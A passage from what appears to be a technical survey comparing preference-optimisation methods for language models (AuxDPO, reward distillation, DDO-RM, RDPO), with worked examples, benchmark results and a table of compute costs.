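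$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(m_i + \delta_{w,i} - \delta_{l,i}\big) + \lambda \left\| \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big( \delta_{w,i} \nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i) + \delta_{l,i} \nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i) \Big) \right\|^2.$$

Without the second term, the offsets could fit every label and the policy would learn nothing. The second term penalises offsets that the policy could fit itself. Ideally, the offsets form a reward whose average stays the same when the policy changes slightly. Adding such a reward doesn't change the RLHF solution when $\beta$ is large. The offsets can therefore fit the part of the true reward that the policy class cannot use, and the policy fits the rest.

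In the earlier example, the policy can only change length, the rewards for short, medium and long answers are 0, 1 and −1, and $\beta = 1$. The ideal constraint makes the offsets for short and long answers equal and leaves the medium one free. The policy alone must then account for the reward difference of 1 between short and long answers, which requires $2\theta = -1$, or $\theta = -0.5$. An offset of 1.5 for the medium answer accounts for the remaining reward differences.

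With unlimited data, this result holds for any mixture of comparisons that determines all three rewards. When 98% of the pairs compared short with medium answers, DPO reached $\theta = 0.91$ and a value of −0.610, compared with 0.042 for AuxDPO's solution and 0.055 for the best policy in the class. When all pairs are equally common, DPO does slightly better than AuxDPO, at 0.051, because $\beta = 1$ is too small for the large-$\beta$ approximation to be accurate. AuxDPO cannot make up for missing comparisons. If the dataset contains only short–medium pairs, the offset for the medium answer can fit them whatever $\theta$ is.

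AuxDPO is similarly stable in Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example. It reaches an expected reward of 1.20 with both balanced and unbalanced data, whereas unbalanced data made DPO worse than the reference policy. AuxDPO still falls short of the 1.42 that exact optimisation would give.

On real models, they trained all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B and tested the answers it generated on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

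| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Two other variants of DPO scored between DPO and AuxDPO in both columns.

These gains are substantial, but the theory may not explain them. The constraint supplies one equation for every trainable parameter, which is 8 billion equations for this model, while a batch of four pairs has only eight offsets. If the eight gradients are linearly independent, the only exact solution is to set every offset to zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. Gopalan and colleagues therefore apply the constraint as a soft penalty and add a small term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The offsets may then help in some other way, such as by absorbing noisy labels.

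AuxDPO is the only remedy here that was tested with different amounts of the model trainable, and its clear lead in the most restricted settings fits the theory. But the table also shows a 12-point lead on unfamiliar data with every parameter trainable, so restricted capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The experiments did not include RLHF for comparison, so they do not show whether AuxDPO moved towards the RLHF solution. AuxDPO discards the offsets after training, so the deployed policy has the same capacity as before, and at best training makes better use of it.

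### Distilling a reward model into the policy

A third approach trains an explicit reward model first, then teaches the policy to reproduce its scores. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) does this with a squared-error loss that matches the policy's implicit reward differences to those of the reward model. The RLHF arm of Shi and colleagues' experiment used the same loss on fresh samples from the policy, but Fisch and colleagues keep the pairs fixed, so training stays offline.

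Distillation replaces each yes-or-no label with a finite target, such as a reward difference of 0.85 when raters split 70–30. Training can stop once the policy matches the target, whereas DPO on a single label would keep increasing the difference. The reward model can also score pairs that no human has labelled, and it can be larger than the policy because it isn't needed after training.

However, the policy's target is no easier to represent. Fisch and colleagues prove that distilling the true reward produces the optimal RLHF policy if the pairs cover every possible response and the policy can be any distribution. With a restricted policy, distillation has the same weakness as DPO, because the loss still gives most weight to the most common pairs. In the length example with 98% short–medium pairs, distilling even a perfect reward model gives $\theta \approx 0.91$, almost exactly DPO's result.

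Fisch and colleagues tested whether distillation makes training more robust to biased data. They used a reward model to judge summaries, then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which it preferred the longer summary between 20% and 80% of the time, so the data could overstate or understate how much length mattered. Distillation performed about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data, particularly with an added penalty for giving low probability to responses that the reference policy would write. In one version, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases and distilled from whichever one the policy could match most closely in each batch.

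All the reward models and policies started from the same small model, PaLM 2-XS, so the experiment did not test capacity. Researchers could test it by distilling one large reward model into progressively smaller policies and training DPO policies of the same sizes on the original comparisons. If distillation's lead over DPO grew as the policies shrank, distillation would be helping small models in particular. However, better labels could still explain the lead unless the pairs and labels used for the two methods were equally informative.

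*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) combines distillation with preference learning in one loss and needs neither a reference model nor an ensemble. Distillation therefore takes less compute, but the policy still has to reproduce the learned rewards.

### Changing the policy step or adding ratings

Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, also begin with a learned reward, but they turn it into target probabilities for a small set of candidate answers. The policy's average log probability per token gives each candidate a share $p_i$, and the shares sum to one. The reward model then supplies a score $r_i$, and the target is

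$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{\eta r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\eta r_j/\tau}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose two candidates have shares of 0.4 and 0.6, the first has a reward 1 higher, and $\eta/\tau = 1$. The first candidate's target share is 0.64, and the policy trains towards it.

This is the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, applied to a few candidates instead of every possible response. The normalising sum is easy to compute because it has only one term per candidate. But the target doesn't specify how to divide a good answer's probability among its tokens, so the network still has to learn that. There is also no fixed reference policy, so repeated training on the same candidates would keep moving probability towards the one with the highest reward.

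Zhang and colleagues compared DDO-RM with DPO on Pythia-410M, with only the preferred and rejected responses as candidates. Over three seeds, accuracy on held-out pairs was 52.4% with DPO and 56.0% with DDO-RM, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and acknowledge that the fairest comparison would be PPO with the same reward model. The experiment used one model size, so it didn't test the effect of capacity.

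Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add to each comparison a *rating gap* $g$, an estimate of how much better the preferred response is. Their RDPO loss for a pair with implicit reward margin $m$ is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, g\Big),$$

where a smaller $\beta_1$ places more trust in the ratings. If $m = 0.8$, $g = 1$ and $\beta_1 = \beta$, the loss is 0.80 instead of DPO's 0.37, so the policy has a stronger reason to separate the two responses further. A second version, ML-RDPO, adds the ordinary DPO loss to a distillation loss with the ratings as targets. It can use comparisons and ratings from different prompts.

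In theory, ratings reduce the number of comparisons needed. The error bound that Viano and colleagues give for DPO contains a factor of $e^{4R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 163,000 when $R_{\max}$ is 3, and sufficiently accurate ratings remove it. But the analysis assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy for every reward in the allowed range, so it excludes policy classes with too little capacity.

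Viano and colleagues tested RDPO and ML-RDPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting models, followed by ML-RDPO, both ahead of DPO and distillation. The policies were no larger and DPO had only the comparisons, so the experiments show the value of better labels.

### What the changes cost

Most of these methods bring back some of the work that DPO was designed to avoid:

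| Method | Models needed while the policy trains | Extra work compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy, reference | – |
| PRIME | Policy, implicit reward model, usually a reference | Generating and checking new answers; training the reward model alongside the policy |
| AuxDPO | Policy, reference | Computing the reference model's gradients; storing two offsets per pair |
| Distillation | Policy, reference | Training one or more reward models; scoring each pair once |
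| DDO-RM | Policy, reward model | Training the reward model; scoring the candidates |
| RDPO and ML-RDPO | Policy, reference | Collecting ratings |

PRIME can use the policy's earlier log probabilities instead of a separate reference model, and Cui and colleagues found that this worked about as well. DDO-RM can drop the reward model during policy training if the candidates are fixed, because the candidates' scores never change.

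Distillation adds fairly little computation once the reward model exists. Scoring a finished response is much faster than generating one, and a developer can score all the pairs in parallel before policy training starts.

AuxDPO adds no network but can use much more memory than DPO. When Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, most of the GPUs used 82.4 GiB each with AuxDPO and 29.4 GiB with DPO. Much of the difference was memory that the software had reserved but was not using when measured, so a more careful implementation might need less.
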